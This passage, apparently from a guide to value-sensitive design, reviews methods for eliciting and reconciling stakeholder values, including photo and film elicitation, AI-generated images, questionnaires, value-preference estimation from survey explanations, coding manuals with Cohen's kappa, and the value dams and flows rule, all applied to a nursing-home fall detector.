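Tuomela, de Castro Tomé and colleagues also measured electricity use. In *Impacts of home energy management systems on electricity consumption*, they report that the systems cut consumption by up to 30% in the winter months, with large differences between households. Consumption fell even in homes that valued comfort over savings or the environment. Those families could still have reported their values accurately, because the software did much of the saving, and if the house also felt more comfortable, they didn't have to choose. Value preferences predict behaviour only when the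 design makes people give up one thing they value for another.

### Films of a product that doesn't exist yet

A short film can show how a planned product would fit into someone's day and how people nearby might react to it, without anyone having to build a working version. Friedman and colleagues treat mock-ups, prototypes and field deployments as a single VSD method, and a filmed prototype falls between a mock-up and a field deployment.

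In 2009, Woelfer and David Hendry used such films in a project with small, locally run agencies that help homeless young people. They designed four prototypes for presenting information about services, including an "InfoBike" and a "Slat Wall". They made three short videos, each stressing a different value, to show how young people, staff and volunteers would use the prototypes. The feedback suggested that the designs could be useful and practical once refined.

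This feedback is mainly about whether the designs would work. To find out which value matters more to a viewer, a team needs films that show different values but are otherwise as similar as possible. Otherwise the viewer may prefer one film for an unrelated reason, such as liking the bicycle in it.

For the fall detector, the team could film one actress falling in one room and make three endings. In the first, only the night nurse receives the alarm. In the second, the woman's son receives it too. In the third, the woman has thirty seconds to cancel the alarm before it reaches anyone. A resident who prefers the third ending shows that she wants control over the alarm, and the interviewer can ask whether she would still want that control if the woman had hit her head. Different residents should see the endings in different orders.

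The team also has to decide how the story ends. If help always arrives in time, the films promote the detector, so each version should be paired with one that shows a false alarm, such as the detector going off because someone dropped a pillow.

Films are less suitable for drawing out memories. Harper quotes the critic John Berger, who thought that people remember more when a stimulus is sharp and isolated, and less when it is comprehensive. This was an observation about black-and-white photographs, not an experimental result. But a film shows what happened before and after the fall, so the resident supplies less of the story herself than she would with a photograph of an empty bathroom.

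### Images from an AI generator

In *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods*, Figoli, Arzberger and colleagues (2025) replaced participants' photographs with images from Midjourney, an AI image generator. They did this because someone who associates tranquillity with the countryside may have trouble photographing it in a city, and few people have the skill to photograph an abstract idea. Generated images are also quick to produce, and the researchers hoped that unexpected details would make people think.

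They tested the method on six PhD students from their own professional network, in sessions of about 20 minutes. The value was well-being. A session went like this:

1. The student defined well-being and chose three keywords from the definition.
2. The researcher put the keywords into a fixed prompt, which asked for "a poetic scene of well-being" in an expressionist style. The settings favoured variety and excluded close-ups.
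3. The generator produced four images. The student described them, then related them to her own memories and feelings.
4. The student chose three new keywords, and the researcher repeated the process until there had been three rounds.
5. The student looked at all 12 images and defined well-being again.

The table shows the main elements of each student's first and final definitions:

| Student | First definition | Final definition |
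|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal, physical, emotional, promoting, spiritual | Connecting, journey, self |
| 2 | Feeling well in mind and body | Connection with nature, community and freedom |
| 3 | Being happy and free of stress, having time | Tranquillity, freedom and openness |
| 4 | Physical and mental health, having energy, doing things | Feeling capable, connection with other people, surroundings |
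| 5 | Health of mind and body | The mind, reflection, one's state and position |
| 6 | Agency, time, the body | Freedom and agency, beauty, isolation |

Five of the six students first defined well-being in terms of physical and mental health, and the final definitions were more personal. The second student first described feeling at home in her body and mind. By the end, she said that well-being was "not about one person or about me at all", but about the natural environment and the people around her.

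Some images reminded students of their own lives, and others led them to imagine an ideal life. Students also used images that seemed wrong to explain what was missing. One student saw a boy with other people out of his reach and began to talk about support from others. Another, who thought of well-being as moving from one state to another, pointed to fading, fragmented colours and described "slowly disintegrating". The metaphor was easier to follow because the interviewer could see the same colours.

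Figoli and colleagues conclude that the images helped people refine and express their understanding of well-being without fundamentally changing it. The study supports this only weakly. It had no control group, and 20 minutes of conversation about well-being might change someone's definition even without pictures. Some students also dropped parts of their first definition, which looks like more than refinement.

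The researchers acknowledge that the images could steer people towards associations that don't reflect their real views, and their results give some reason to worry. Freedom appears in three of the six final definitions but in none of the first ones. These students may have realised on reflection that freedom was important to them, or the images may have influenced them. They had all looked at images from one generator, with a prompt that encouraged wide, expansive scenes, which can easily suggest freedom.

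The procedure may also amplify an accidental suggestion. If the generator happens to draw a forest in the second round, the student may choose "nature" as a keyword, and the third round will contain more forests. By the final question, she will seem to have had nature in mind from the start.

This affects the ranking that Figoli and colleagues propose. They judge how relevant each part of a definition is by how often the person mentioned it, how much detail she gave, and how closely she connected it with other parts. For the second student, nature and connection ranked highest and being at peace with death ranked lowest. The researchers offer the ranking only as a first guide for interpreting an interview. The ranking resembles value estimation, but it measures how much a person talked about each topic. People may talk most about what the images show, and they may say little about death because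 it is painful.

A better test would have three groups discuss the same value for the same length of time, one with generated images, one with their own photographs and one with no pictures. Figoli and colleagues plan to compare generated images with photographs. Giving some participants images based on another person's keywords would also help. If their final definitions moved towards that person's keywords, the images would be strongly influencing how participants define the value.

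For the fall detector, a team could make more limited use of generated images by taking one picture of a bathroom and producing versions with a camera, a floor sensor or an alarm cord, while everything else stayed the same. No real resident would have to appear in them. The team would still have to check the images for bias, because the prompt "an old woman's room" may produce a stereotype that residents find insulting.

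### A protocol for the interview

Before showing any pictures, the interviewer should ask the resident what matters to her about being alone and about being looked after, and write down the answer. The team can then compare this answer with what the resident says later.

Six to eight pictures are probably enough for an hour. The students in the AI study saw 12 in about 20 minutes, which left less than two minutes for each, including time for the definitions and keywords. If the resident takes the photographs, she could have a camera for a week and then choose the ones she wants to discuss. The interviewer can ask why she left out the others, but she must be free not to answer, because a picture she decided not to show may concern something she finds hard to discuss.

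If the team chooses the pictures, it should check for any that favor a particular answer. A photograph of a woman lying on the floor gives viewers a reason to want a detector, and one of a camera above a shower gives them a reason to reject it. The team can include both or neither. It can also ask a resident, a nurse and a relative to choose a few pictures each, so that the selection doesn't reflect only the designers' concerns.

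The questions should move from the picture to the resident's life, and should not name a value before she does:

1. What do you see here?
2. What happens in a place like this on an ordinary day?
3. Is there anything here that you would want to keep or change?
4. Why is that important to you?

"How does this camera affect your privacy?" is a poor opening question, because the resident then knows which value to talk about. If the resident hasn't mentioned privacy by the end, the interviewer can ask about it then, and should record that the resident didn't bring it up.

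She should then ask what the pictures leave out. With the resident's own photographs, she can ask what the resident wanted to photograph but couldn't. The answer might be the corridor at night, or a son who no longer visits. With the team's pictures, she can ask the resident what picture to add and which one to throw away.

Consent has to cover the people in the photographs as well as the person taking them. A resident who photographs the dining room may include a neighbour with dementia who can't consent. The simplest rule is to photograph only places and objects. If someone appears in a picture, the team needs permission to use it in the interview and separate permission to publish it. Blurring a face won't protect someone in a home where everybody recognises their clothes. The team should also keep the pictures away from managers, since a photograph of a propped-open fire door could get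 a nurse into trouble.

Finally, the team should check the transcript for signs that a picture or the interviewer led the resident. Jenkings, Woodward and Winter (2008), in *The Emergent Production of Analysis in Photo Elicitation*, examine an example from their interviews about military photographs. One man had posed in front of an Irish Republican mural in Belfast. The interviewer suggested that by taking the picture home, the man had almost taken something from the people who put the mural there. The man agreed that it was their trophy and that he had taken it away, then added, "I hadn't thought about that".

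He may have discovered something true about the photograph or accepted an interpretation that sounded clever. The transcript doesn't show which, but it does show that the interviewer helped produce the idea. A team can therefore record whether each value first came from the resident, the interviewer or something visible in a picture.

Researchers should be cautious about a value that a resident mentions only while looking at one picture, or that she never connects with her own life. Showing different sets of pictures to different residents also helps reveal whether a picture prompted the value. If only those who saw the picture of the camera above the shower talk about dignity, the picture probably prompted it. The interviewer can return a week later without any pictures and repeat the opening question. If a resident from that group now brings up dignity herself and describes the morning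 when the nurse walked in on her, the picture reminded her of something she already cared about.

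## Compare the methods and handle disagreement between them

A team that uses several methods to estimate stakeholder values has to decide what to do when the results disagree. For example, a nursing-home resident may put security first in a questionnaire, cross out the bathroom sensor in a design session, and photograph the garden when asked what matters to her. Researchers at Delft University of Technology first studied this problem by using three methods with the same people, and later by comparing people's choices with the reasons they gave.

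### Three methods, six people

In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz and colleagues compared the PVQ, photo interviews and photo tags. They were working on software to help people negotiate job contracts, so they focused mainly on what people value about work. The six participants, aged 24 to 53, were an IT consultant, a communications manager, a senior manager, two part-time university employees with small children, and a man who had recently started a business.

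Over one week, each person photographed things that were important in daily life, taking at least five pictures at work and five at home, then uploaded and tagged them. The researchers didn't suggest any tags or define "value", because they wanted to see how people understood the word. Participants then chose which pictures to discuss, so they could photograph an intimate moment without having to talk about it.

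Participants filled in the PVQ after taking their photographs and the day before the interview, so the questionnaire could not influence the photographs and the interview could not influence the questionnaire. In the interview, they went through the pictures one by one and explained why they had taken them, while the researcher interrupted as little as possible.

The three methods produced different kinds of words, so the researchers translated the tags and interview themes into Schwartz's ten values. For example, they matched "fun" and "happiness" to hedonism, and "creativity", "freedom" and "work-life balance" to self-direction. They then checked whether the values each person had rated at least "somewhat like me" in the PVQ appeared in the tags and the interview.

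An earlier paper by Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, *Self-Reflection on Personal Values to support Value-Sensitive Design*, lists the results for everyone except the business owner. The table shows the high PVQ scores in order, with a selection of the themes and tags:

| Person | High PVQ scores | Interview themes | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT consultant | Hedonism, achievement, universalism, self-direction | Fun, getting work done, freedom, security | Responsibility, fun, pride, calm |
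| Communications manager | Self-direction, stimulation, achievement, then a tie between hedonism, universalism and benevolence | Being social, exploring new things, independence | Friends, parties, freedom, learning |
| Senior manager | Hedonism, then a tie between self-direction and benevolence, then universalism | Fun, results, recognition, pride, health | Fun, results, proud, team spirit |
| First university employee | Self-direction, then a tie between hedonism and security | Family safety, freedom, work-life balance | Safety, love, security, creativity |
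| Second university employee | Self-direction, hedonism | Teamwork, efficiency, health, challenge | Good teamwork, practical, happy |

Most values appeared in all three sources, but no participant's results fully matched across them. Four of the six participants scored high on universalism, which covers the welfare of all people and of nature, yet the value was almost absent from their tags and interviews. Only the senior manager came close to expressing it, when he talked about being tolerant towards his children.

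He also talked a lot about results, recognition and pride, which the researchers classed as achievement, but achievement was not among his high scores. The business owner never mentioned power, although it was his fourth-highest value in the PVQ. He said he had turned down two contracts because they didn't fit his philosophy, which the researchers interpreted as self-direction.

The PVQ may still be accurate despite these mismatches, because it asks about people and nature in general, while the photo task asked about daily life. Someone can care about strangers but have nothing to photograph that week that shows it. Pommeranz and colleagues suggest that the business owner's answers may reflect a difference between what he believes is important and what seems to be important in his daily life. He may also have been unwilling to tell an interviewer that he likes power. His tags provide little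 evidence either way because he described his pictures instead of using value words.

The interviews were best at connecting a value to a situation. The senior manager had photographed a traffic jam, and explained that being alone in the car with music was a welcome break from his busy working life. Without the interview, the connection was often hard to see. For example, one participant had tagged a picture of a laptop on a dinner table with "calm".

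Even together, the three methods were better at identifying values than at estimating how much of one value a person would give up for another. Few people mentioned a trade-off, though the IT consultant said he had given up a job about 20 minutes from home for one he would enjoy more.

Participants also differed in which tasks they found hard. Four of the six had trouble with the PVQ, and several struggled to sum up a picture in one value word. Pommeranz and colleagues conclude that a team should combine methods and help people reflect, and they propose a phone application for this purpose.

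### What the matching can hide

The study's six participants are enough to show that the methods can disagree about the same person and to suggest what each method tends to miss, but too few to show how often this happens. The study also can't show which method was right, because there was no independent record of what each person valued.

The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all five people in the table scored high on both self-direction and hedonism. The IT consultant's remarks about fun and freedom would also have matched the second university employee's questionnaire. A larger study could compare each interview with the PVQ scores of a randomly chosen other participant. If those pairs matched almost as well as the real ones, the agreement would be only weak evidence that the methods identify an individual's values.

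The translation into Schwartz's values also affects the result. The researchers counted work-life balance as self-direction, but a mother of small children may want it mainly for her children's sake, which would be benevolence. Counting it as benevolence would create a new mismatch for the first university employee, who did not score high on that value. To reduce this problem, two people can match the labels to Schwartz's values independently, without seeing the PVQ scores, and report how often they agree.

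Finally, Pommeranz and colleagues used a fixed cut-off on the rating scale. Seven of the business owner's ten values passed it, but only two of the second university employee's did. The researchers tentatively conclude that the PVQ didn't work well for her. But she may give lower ratings than he does, which they could have corrected for by subtracting each person's mean rating.

### When choices and reasons conflict

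People's choices can also conflict with the reasons they give. Suppose most supporters of a solar-panel subsidy cite environmental reasons, but one resident who votes for it writes only that it will save her money. Her vote suggests that she values sustainability, while her explanation suggests that she values low costs.

*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for such cases. It uses the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân that also supplied comments for Axies. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or becoming a major energy supplier. They could then explain each choice in writing, and four annotators labelled the values in these explanations. The study used five of the most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape,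 leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

The method starts with a table of which values are relevant to which policy. A value counts as relevant if at least 20 explanations of that policy mentioned it. The table is the same for everyone at first. To rank a person's values from her choices alone, the method gives each value the sum of the points she assigned to the policies for which it is relevant:

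score(v) = Σ relevant(v, o) × points(o),

where the sum runs over all policies *o*, and relevant(v, o) is 1 or 0. To rank her values from her explanations alone, it counts how often she mentioned each one.

The combined method starts from the choices and uses the explanations to correct the table for each person:

1. It compares her explanations with each other. Suppose she supports a leading role for the municipality because of leadership, and supports action by residents because of self-determination. If the table links both values to both policies, the method removes self-determination from the first policy and leadership from the second.
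2. It compares her explanations with the ranking. If a value she didn't mention ranks above one she did, the method removes the unmentioned value from the policy she was explaining, then calculates the scores again.
3. If two values are still tied and she mentioned only one of them, that one goes first.

The second step makes the most difference. In an invented example, a nursing-home resident divides 100 points among three ways of dealing with falls: 50 to a floor sensor, 40 to an alarm cord and 10 to nightly visits from a nurse.

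| Value | Floor sensor (50) | Alarm cord (40) | Nightly visits (10) | Score from choices | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Independence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Her choices put safety first, then privacy, then independence. But her explanations for the sensor ("it can't see me") and the cord ("nobody is watching") are both about privacy, and she doesn't explain the 10 points for nightly visits. Since safety ranks above privacy and she didn't mention safety, the method removes it from the sensor and the cord. Safety keeps only the 10 points from the nightly visits, so the new order is privacy, independence, safety.

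This order is partly an artefact of the method. The resident mentioned neither safety nor independence, but the method lowered only safety, because independence already ranked below privacy. Independence therefore overtook safety without any evidence that she cares about it more.

### Why reasons get priority

Siebert and colleagues prioritize reasons based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". On this view, someone who values privacy is disposed to treat it as a reason in decisions where it matters. If privacy influenced her choice, her explanation should therefore mention it. She may still sometimes put something else first, for instance by sharing a photograph of herself at a conference because she wants recognition. But if she never treats privacy as a reason, she probably doesn't value it.

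This argument is reasonable when there is a lot of evidence about how someone deliberates, but a survey comment box provides much less. The nursing-home resident may not have mentioned safety because all three options are meant to keep her safe, so safety gave her no reason to prefer one over another. People explaining a choice tend to mention what distinguishes the options, so they can leave out a very important value that all the options serve equally well.

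Ranking by choices has a similar weakness. In the energy survey, cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it always scored 100, just as safety did in the example. Cost-effectiveness therefore ranked first or tied for first for every participant, however they divided their points.

### Comparing the rankings with human judgement

To test the methods, Siebert and colleagues picked pairs of values from cases where the methods disagreed. Two evaluators, who knew the consultation but not the methods, read each participant's choices and explanations and judged which of the two values mattered more to that person. They could also call the values equal or say that they didn't know.

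The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons, of which 766 remained after the researchers removed the "don't know" answers. In 269 cases both evaluators had judged the same pair, but they agreed in only 122 of them (kappa 0.247). On these 122, the combined method matched the evaluators 3.31 times as well as the ranking from choices alone did.

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues later compared the same judgements with recalculated rankings and got a ratio of 2.64. The later table corrects an error in the 2022 table, which had counted cooperation as relevant to large-scale energy generation although only 17 explanations mentioned it. The ranking from explanations alone did almost as well as the combined method, so most of the improvement seems to come from the explanations.

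The ratio makes the method look more accurate than the evidence supports. The ranking from choices was a weak baseline because it put cost-effectiveness first for everyone. The evaluators also read the same explanations the method used, and nobody asked the participants whether their rankings were right. If two informed readers disagree on more than half of the pairs, many explanations probably contain too little information to determine the order.

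The choice of method would matter to the municipality. Liscio and colleagues report these average rankings, though some neighbouring places did not differ significantly:

| Place | Choices alone | Explanations alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost-effectiveness | Leadership | Cost-effectiveness |
| 2 | Nature and landscape | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape |
| 3 | Cooperation | Nature and landscape | Self-determination |
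| 4 | Self-determination | Self-determination | Leadership |
| 5 | Leadership | Cooperation | Cooperation |

Leadership moves from last in the first ranking to first in the second. The annotators found it 458 times, 349 of them in explanations of one policy, "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you". Similarly, 305 of the 391 mentions of self-determination came from explanations of "Inhabitants do it themselves". Some participants may have repeated the policy's wording when they explained why they liked it. If so, the number of mentions partly reflects how the survey's designers phrased the options.

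### Choosing whom to question

A team could settle a conflict between a person's choices and explanations by asking the person about it, but it may not have time to ask everyone. Liscio and colleagues therefore designed a system in which a language model labels the values in each explanation. The system picks the people whose choices and explanations conflict most and asks them whether the labels are correct. Their answers help train the model, which should improve the estimates for everyone else.

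The system measures conflict with the Kemeny distance, which compares two rankings one pair of values at a time. A pair adds 2 if the rankings put it in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking ties the two values, and 0 if the rankings agree. The nursing-home resident's choices rank safety first, then privacy, then independence. Her explanations alone put privacy first and leave the other two tied. The two rankings reverse safety and privacy, which adds 2, and only one ties safety and independence, which adds 1, so the distance is 3.

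In the test, one round went like this:

1. The researchers trained the model on labelled explanations, starting with those from 10% of the participants.
2. The model predicted the values in everyone else's explanations.
3. The system ranked each remaining person's values twice, once from choices and once from the predicted labels, and calculated the distance between the rankings.
4. It picked the 39 people with the largest distances, about 5% of those available.
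5. The researchers added the correct labels for those people's explanations and started the next round.

The consultation was already over, so the researchers took the "correct" labels from the annotators' earlier work instead of questioning participants. They compared the system with two other strategies, one that picked the explanations the model was least certain about and one that picked people at random.

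The system did no better than random selection. Under all three strategies, the model approached its best performance after training on about 30% of the explanations, and the estimated rankings improved at a similar rate. Early on, picking uncertain explanations gave slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

Liscio and colleagues suggest two reasons for this null result. The accuracy of the rankings depended mostly on how well the model labelled explanations, and it learned to label them about equally well from any of the samples. The distance may also be a poor guide to whom to ask, because large distances were common in this survey, with an average of 8.0 out of a maximum of 20 for five values.

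The distance can also be as high for someone who mentions no values as for someone whose explanations contradict her choices. If a second resident made the same choices as the first but mentioned no values, her explanations would leave all three values tied. Each of the three pairs would add 1, so her distance would also be 3. With five values, such a person could score 10, which is above the survey's average. Liscio and colleagues found that their system tended to pick people who had written fewer explanations than average.

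The model in the test was small, with about 125 million parameters. A larger one might label explanations more accurately, but it still couldn't identify values when people left the explanation blank. A team could ask people who wrote very little for more detail, and count only the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

The null result is about whom to ask first. The test didn't cover whether people's estimates improve when someone shows them the conflict and asks them to explain it.

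### Are values found or formed?

Liscio and colleagues list two possible sources of conflict. The system may have misread an explanation, or the person may really be inconsistent, for example because she doesn't act on what she values. Both assume that she already has a ranking of values. But she may have had no settled ranking for a device she had never thought about, and worked one out while answering. Iversen, Halskov and Leong made a similar claim about participants in design sessions.

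Some of the strongest evidence that people form their answers as they go comes from experiments on "choice blindness", in which researchers secretly change people's answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

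Other studies suggest that such changes can influence what people then prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier experiments in which people explained why they had chosen an option they had rejected, and some even liked it more seconds later. *Depolarizing American voters*, a 2020 study, gave people in the United States false feedback about their own survey answers, which made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. According to the study, people infer their reasons from the answers they seem to have given.

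Choice blindness, in which people defend answers they didn't give, is a problem for any method that gives more weight to people's reasons than to their choices. Participants in the energy survey divided their points before explaining them, so some may have looked at the points and thought of a plausible reason. But nobody had changed their answers, and choice blindness experiments show only that people can invent reasons, not that they usually do. Some people in those experiments may also accept a reversed answer because they assume they misread the question.

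Preferences can also appear to change because of measurement error. In a common type of experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down, as if choosing had changed what people like. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a methodological review, explains how this can happen even if preferences stay the same. The first ratings contain some error, and the choice reveals which item the person slightly preferred all along.

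One solution is to have people choose without knowing which item is which, as one experiment did with four-year-olds. A blind choice reveals nothing about existing preferences, so it can't produce this artefact. The review calls the design elegant but says other flaws make the findings hard to interpret. Similarly, a resident who rates privacy and safety equally, chooses the alarm cord, and then rates privacy higher may have valued privacy slightly more from the start.

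For *Values and argumentation in collaborative design*, researchers observed meetings in which four groups of four people designed sustainable neighbourhoods. When values conflicted, participants didn't give up their own values during the meetings. They renegotiated what the proposals meant to see whether these were compatible with their values. This suggests that people can change how they interpret a proposal without changing their values, but the sample was small, and people may be reluctant to back down in front of others.

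If a resident objects to the floor sensor on Monday and accepts it on Friday, she may have learned in between that it only registers pressure and can't film her. Her opinion of the sensor has changed, but she may value privacy as much as before. A team should ask her what she thinks the sensor does before concluding that her values have changed.

This evidence suggests that people often already hold general values but may not rank them for a particular device until someone asks. A resident has probably cared about privacy for decades, but she is less likely to have decided how long she would risk lying on the floor after a fall to keep a sensor out of her bathroom.

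### What people do when they talk about values

Discursive psychologists study what people do by talking, such as justifying themselves or avoiding blame. They treat an interview answer as something a person does for a particular listener. Their view gives reason to doubt that an answer reports a preference in someone's mind, which all the methods above assume.

Cooper (2023), in *Navigating expectations for sustainable product design*, used this approach on interviews with sixteen product designers and recordings of seven conference panels. The designers worked on products such as furniture, packaging and vehicles. Cooper sought designers interested in sustainability, mostly through LinkedIn, and asked them how decisions were made in a recent project and what role their values played. *Documentation for ‘design decision-making 2020 interviews’ (DDM2020) data* (2021) records that the video-call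 interviews lasted 45 minutes on average.

The designers accepted that values influenced their decisions, but they mostly explained where their values came from instead of how those values had affected the design. Some talked about childhood experiences in nature. One vehicle designer said he didn't really like cars, and recalled riding his bike as a boy in Yorkshire. Such stories present a designer's concern for the environment as reasonable and long-standing rather than as a personal bias.

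*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) concludes that asking people to identify their values may be problematic, because their answers may serve to manage their identity in that situation. This concern applies directly to VSD. *Constructing accounts of decision-making in sustainable design* describes a related pattern in which designers first presented their decisions as rational, then undermined this account by "confessing" to intuition.

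These designers had a professional reputation to protect, and Cooper had contacted them because of their interest in sustainability. A nursing-home resident has other concerns, and if she tells a nurse that she doesn't want to be a burden, she may be describing what she values, showing that she is considerate, or both. The analysis can show what an answer achieves in a conversation, but this doesn't make the answer false. The vehicle designer may care about traffic even if he told the story about his bike to justify himself.

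The designers' answers suggest asking the resident about one event, such as the last time she locked her bathroom door, and what happened next. A researcher learns more this way than by asking "What values guide your decisions?", which encourages people to present themselves in a good light. The resident can still choose a flattering example, but the researcher can ask about details and compare them with what other people saw.

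### Finding the cause of a disagreement

A team can test whether its questions are shaping the answers by varying the order in which it asks them. Half of the residents could write about what matters to them before they divide their points, and the other half afterwards. Random errors in individual answers should mostly cancel out, so if the two groups' average rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the order of the questions has influenced the result.

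For a single resident, the team can write out two rankings of her values, one based on her choices and one on her reasons, and ask which describes her better without saying where each came from. Because people may defend an answer they never gave, the team can add a third ranking that belongs to someone else. If residents often pick the third one, their answers are weak evidence that a ranking is accurate.

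The interviewer can then ask the resident about the difference between her own two rankings. Her answer may point to one of several causes:

| What she says | Likely cause | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| "That's not what I meant" | Someone mislabelled her explanation | Corrects the label |
| "Of course I want to be safe" | The value seemed too obvious to mention | Puts it back and asks how much of it she would give up |
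| "I thought it had a camera" | She misunderstood the option | Explains the device and repeats the choice |
| "I hadn't thought about that" | She is still forming a view | Asks again a few weeks later |

Her explanation may also be something she made up on the spot, so the team shouldn't treat it as final. *Values as Hypotheses* criticises the common assumption that researchers need to understand values better before they can apply them to design. A team can instead treat its estimate as a hypothesis and work out what it predicts. If privacy comes first for the resident in the example, the team should expect her to leave the floor sensor on and refuse a camera, even one that starts only after a fall. If she accepts the camera after trying a mock-up, the team should revisit the safety score that the method cut from 100 to 10.

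## Turn the answers into a design decision

The nursing-home team now has transcripts, sketches and notes on photographs, and must use them to choose a device. The team sorts what people said into categories it can count, asks people to rate a few concrete options, and applies a rule that turns the ratings into a choice. Two reasonable rules can lead to different devices from the same ratings.

### Write a coding manual

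A coding manual is a written set of categories for classifying what people said, wrote or drew. According to Friedman and colleagues, each category has a label, a definition and usually up to three sample responses. Researchers derive the categories partly from the data and partly from their own analysis of the subject, and arrange them in a hierarchy.

In the manual for the plaza camera study, the privacy category covers any appeal to a person's right to decide what others learn about them. Its subcategories include private content ("because it's your personal thoughts and feelings"), legitimate use, anonymity and control. One person spoke of a "property right" in their own image, which the manual puts in a separate property category, as intangible property. A coder without the manual might well have coded it as privacy.

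These manuals can be long. The one for people's sketches of web security has 10 pages, and the one for the plaza interviews has 36. The manual for forum posts about the Telegarden, a garden that people tended over the internet, has 49, and one for chatroom conversations between owners of robotic dogs has 61. The sketch manual covers people's spoken explanations as well as their drawings, which helps because a drawn box could mean many things.

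Part of a manual for the fall detector might look like this (the responses are invented):

| Label | Definition | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: being seen | Objects to someone seeing her body or her room | "Not in my nightdress" |
| Privacy: being known about | Objects to someone learning her habits or who visits her | "They'd know who comes round" |
| Burden on others | Worries about the effect on a relative or nurse | "My daughter would never sleep" |
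| False alarms | Doubts that the device can recognise a fall | "I drop things all day" |

The manual should also show how to code close cases. "I don't want my son getting up at night for me" belongs under burden, while "I don't want my son knowing that I get up at night" belongs under privacy. The team has to decide what counts as one remark and whether a remark can have two codes.

### Check that two people agree

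Two people then code the same remarks without consulting each other. Suppose they go through 100 remarks and decide whether each one is about privacy:

| | Second coder: privacy | Second coder: not privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: privacy | 20 | 10 |
| First coder: not privacy | 5 | 65 |

They agree on 85 remarks, but they would have agreed on many of them by chance. The first coder chose privacy 30% of the time and the second 25%. If they had assigned the codes at random at those rates, both would have said "privacy" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the remarks, and both "not privacy" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so they would have agreed on 60%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 40% that they achieved:

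kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders of the Seattle stories about phones and safety reached about 0.8, while the evaluators in the Dutch energy study reached 0.247.

Rare values often get a low kappa. Suppose the coders also look for dignity, and both find it in one remark. Each also finds it in two remarks where the other doesn't. They agree on 96 of the 100 remarks, yet kappa is only 0.31, because two coders who rarely use a code would agree on most remarks by chance. A team that drops every category with a low kappa will therefore tend to drop values that few people mention. In this example, the team would do better to read all five dignity remarks and report them as quotations.

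If kappa is low for a common category, the coders can compare their disagreements, rewrite the definition and try again on remarks that neither has seen. They should report their agreement as measured before they discussed the remarks. A high kappa shows only that two people apply the manual in the same way. Two young, healthy coders may both misunderstand what a resident means by "I don't want any fuss".

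### What a count leaves out

Suppose a resident says, "I'd have the floor sensor, but not while my sister is staying." A coder who records this only as one mention of privacy leaves out the condition, which the designer most needs to know because it suggests a sensor with a pause button. Counting mentions also gives a passing remark the same weight as a story that took ten minutes to tell.

The team can preserve more of what people said by linking each code to the full remark and keeping a separate list of the conditions they set. It can then use that list to write the options that people will rate. It needs those ratings because the number of people who mention privacy doesn't show how many would refuse a sensor.

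### Value dams and flows

In the value dams and flows method, the team first removes the dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. The flows are the remaining options that many people like.

In an invented example, 100 residents, relatives and staff say whether they like each of four devices, could live with it, or strongly object:

| Option | Strongly object | Like |
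|---|---|---|
| Camera that switches on after a fall | 12 | 60 |
| Floor sensor | 8 | 55 |
| Pendant with a button | 4 | 40 |
| Alarm cord | 2 | 20 |

The outcome depends on how many objections it takes to remove an option:

| Threshold | Removed | Most liked of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Nothing | Camera |
| 10% | Camera | Floor sensor |
| 7% | Camera, floor sensor | Pendant |
| 3% | Camera, floor sensor, pendant | Cord |

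Friedman and colleagues say that projects have used a threshold of about 7% to 10%, but that which threshold is suitable remains an open research question. The range is a rule of thumb with no derivation, and here thresholds of 7% and 10% lead to different devices. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) still list value tensions among eight "grand challenges" for Value Sensitive Design.

Sampling error makes the cut-off even less meaningful. If the 100 people are a random sample from a large chain of homes, 8 objections are compatible with a true share between about 4% and 15%. Estimating the share to within two percentage points would take about 700 people. In the heart implant study, which had 11 usable answers, each person is 9% of the sample, so any one patient could veto a design under a 7% threshold but not under a 10% threshold.

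The rule protects a minority that feels strongly only if it is large enough to meet the threshold. Suppose the two people who object to the cord are the home's only night nurses, who would have to answer it. The rule would ignore their objections because they are 2% of the sample, even though they are 100% of the night staff. The team should therefore calculate the percentages within each stakeholder group as well as overall.

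People who mildly dislike an option can also exaggerate, because a strong objection has more effect than a mild one. Before removing the floor sensor, the team should read the reasons behind the eight objections. If two objectors change their minds when they learn it has no camera, only six objections remain, and the sensor stays in even at 7%. If several others want to switch it off when they have visitors, the team can add the pause button and ask everyone to rate the new version.

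### The company knowledge base

Miller, Friedman, Jancke and Gill (2007) applied dams and flows to CodeCOOP, a system that let employees of a large software company ask questions and share code. Such a system can threaten people's reputations, since someone who asks a silly question may look incompetent and a record of who contributes can affect a colleague's standing.

The researchers applied the rule to company policies as well as software features. The software design covered anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used the system's content. The policies covered whether and how managers would reward contributors in annual performance reviews. According to Friedman and colleagues, the features and policies together addressed the concerns of both contributors and people asking questions. For example, posting anonymously protects someone who asks a basic question, but contributors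 can't get credit in a review for anonymous posts.

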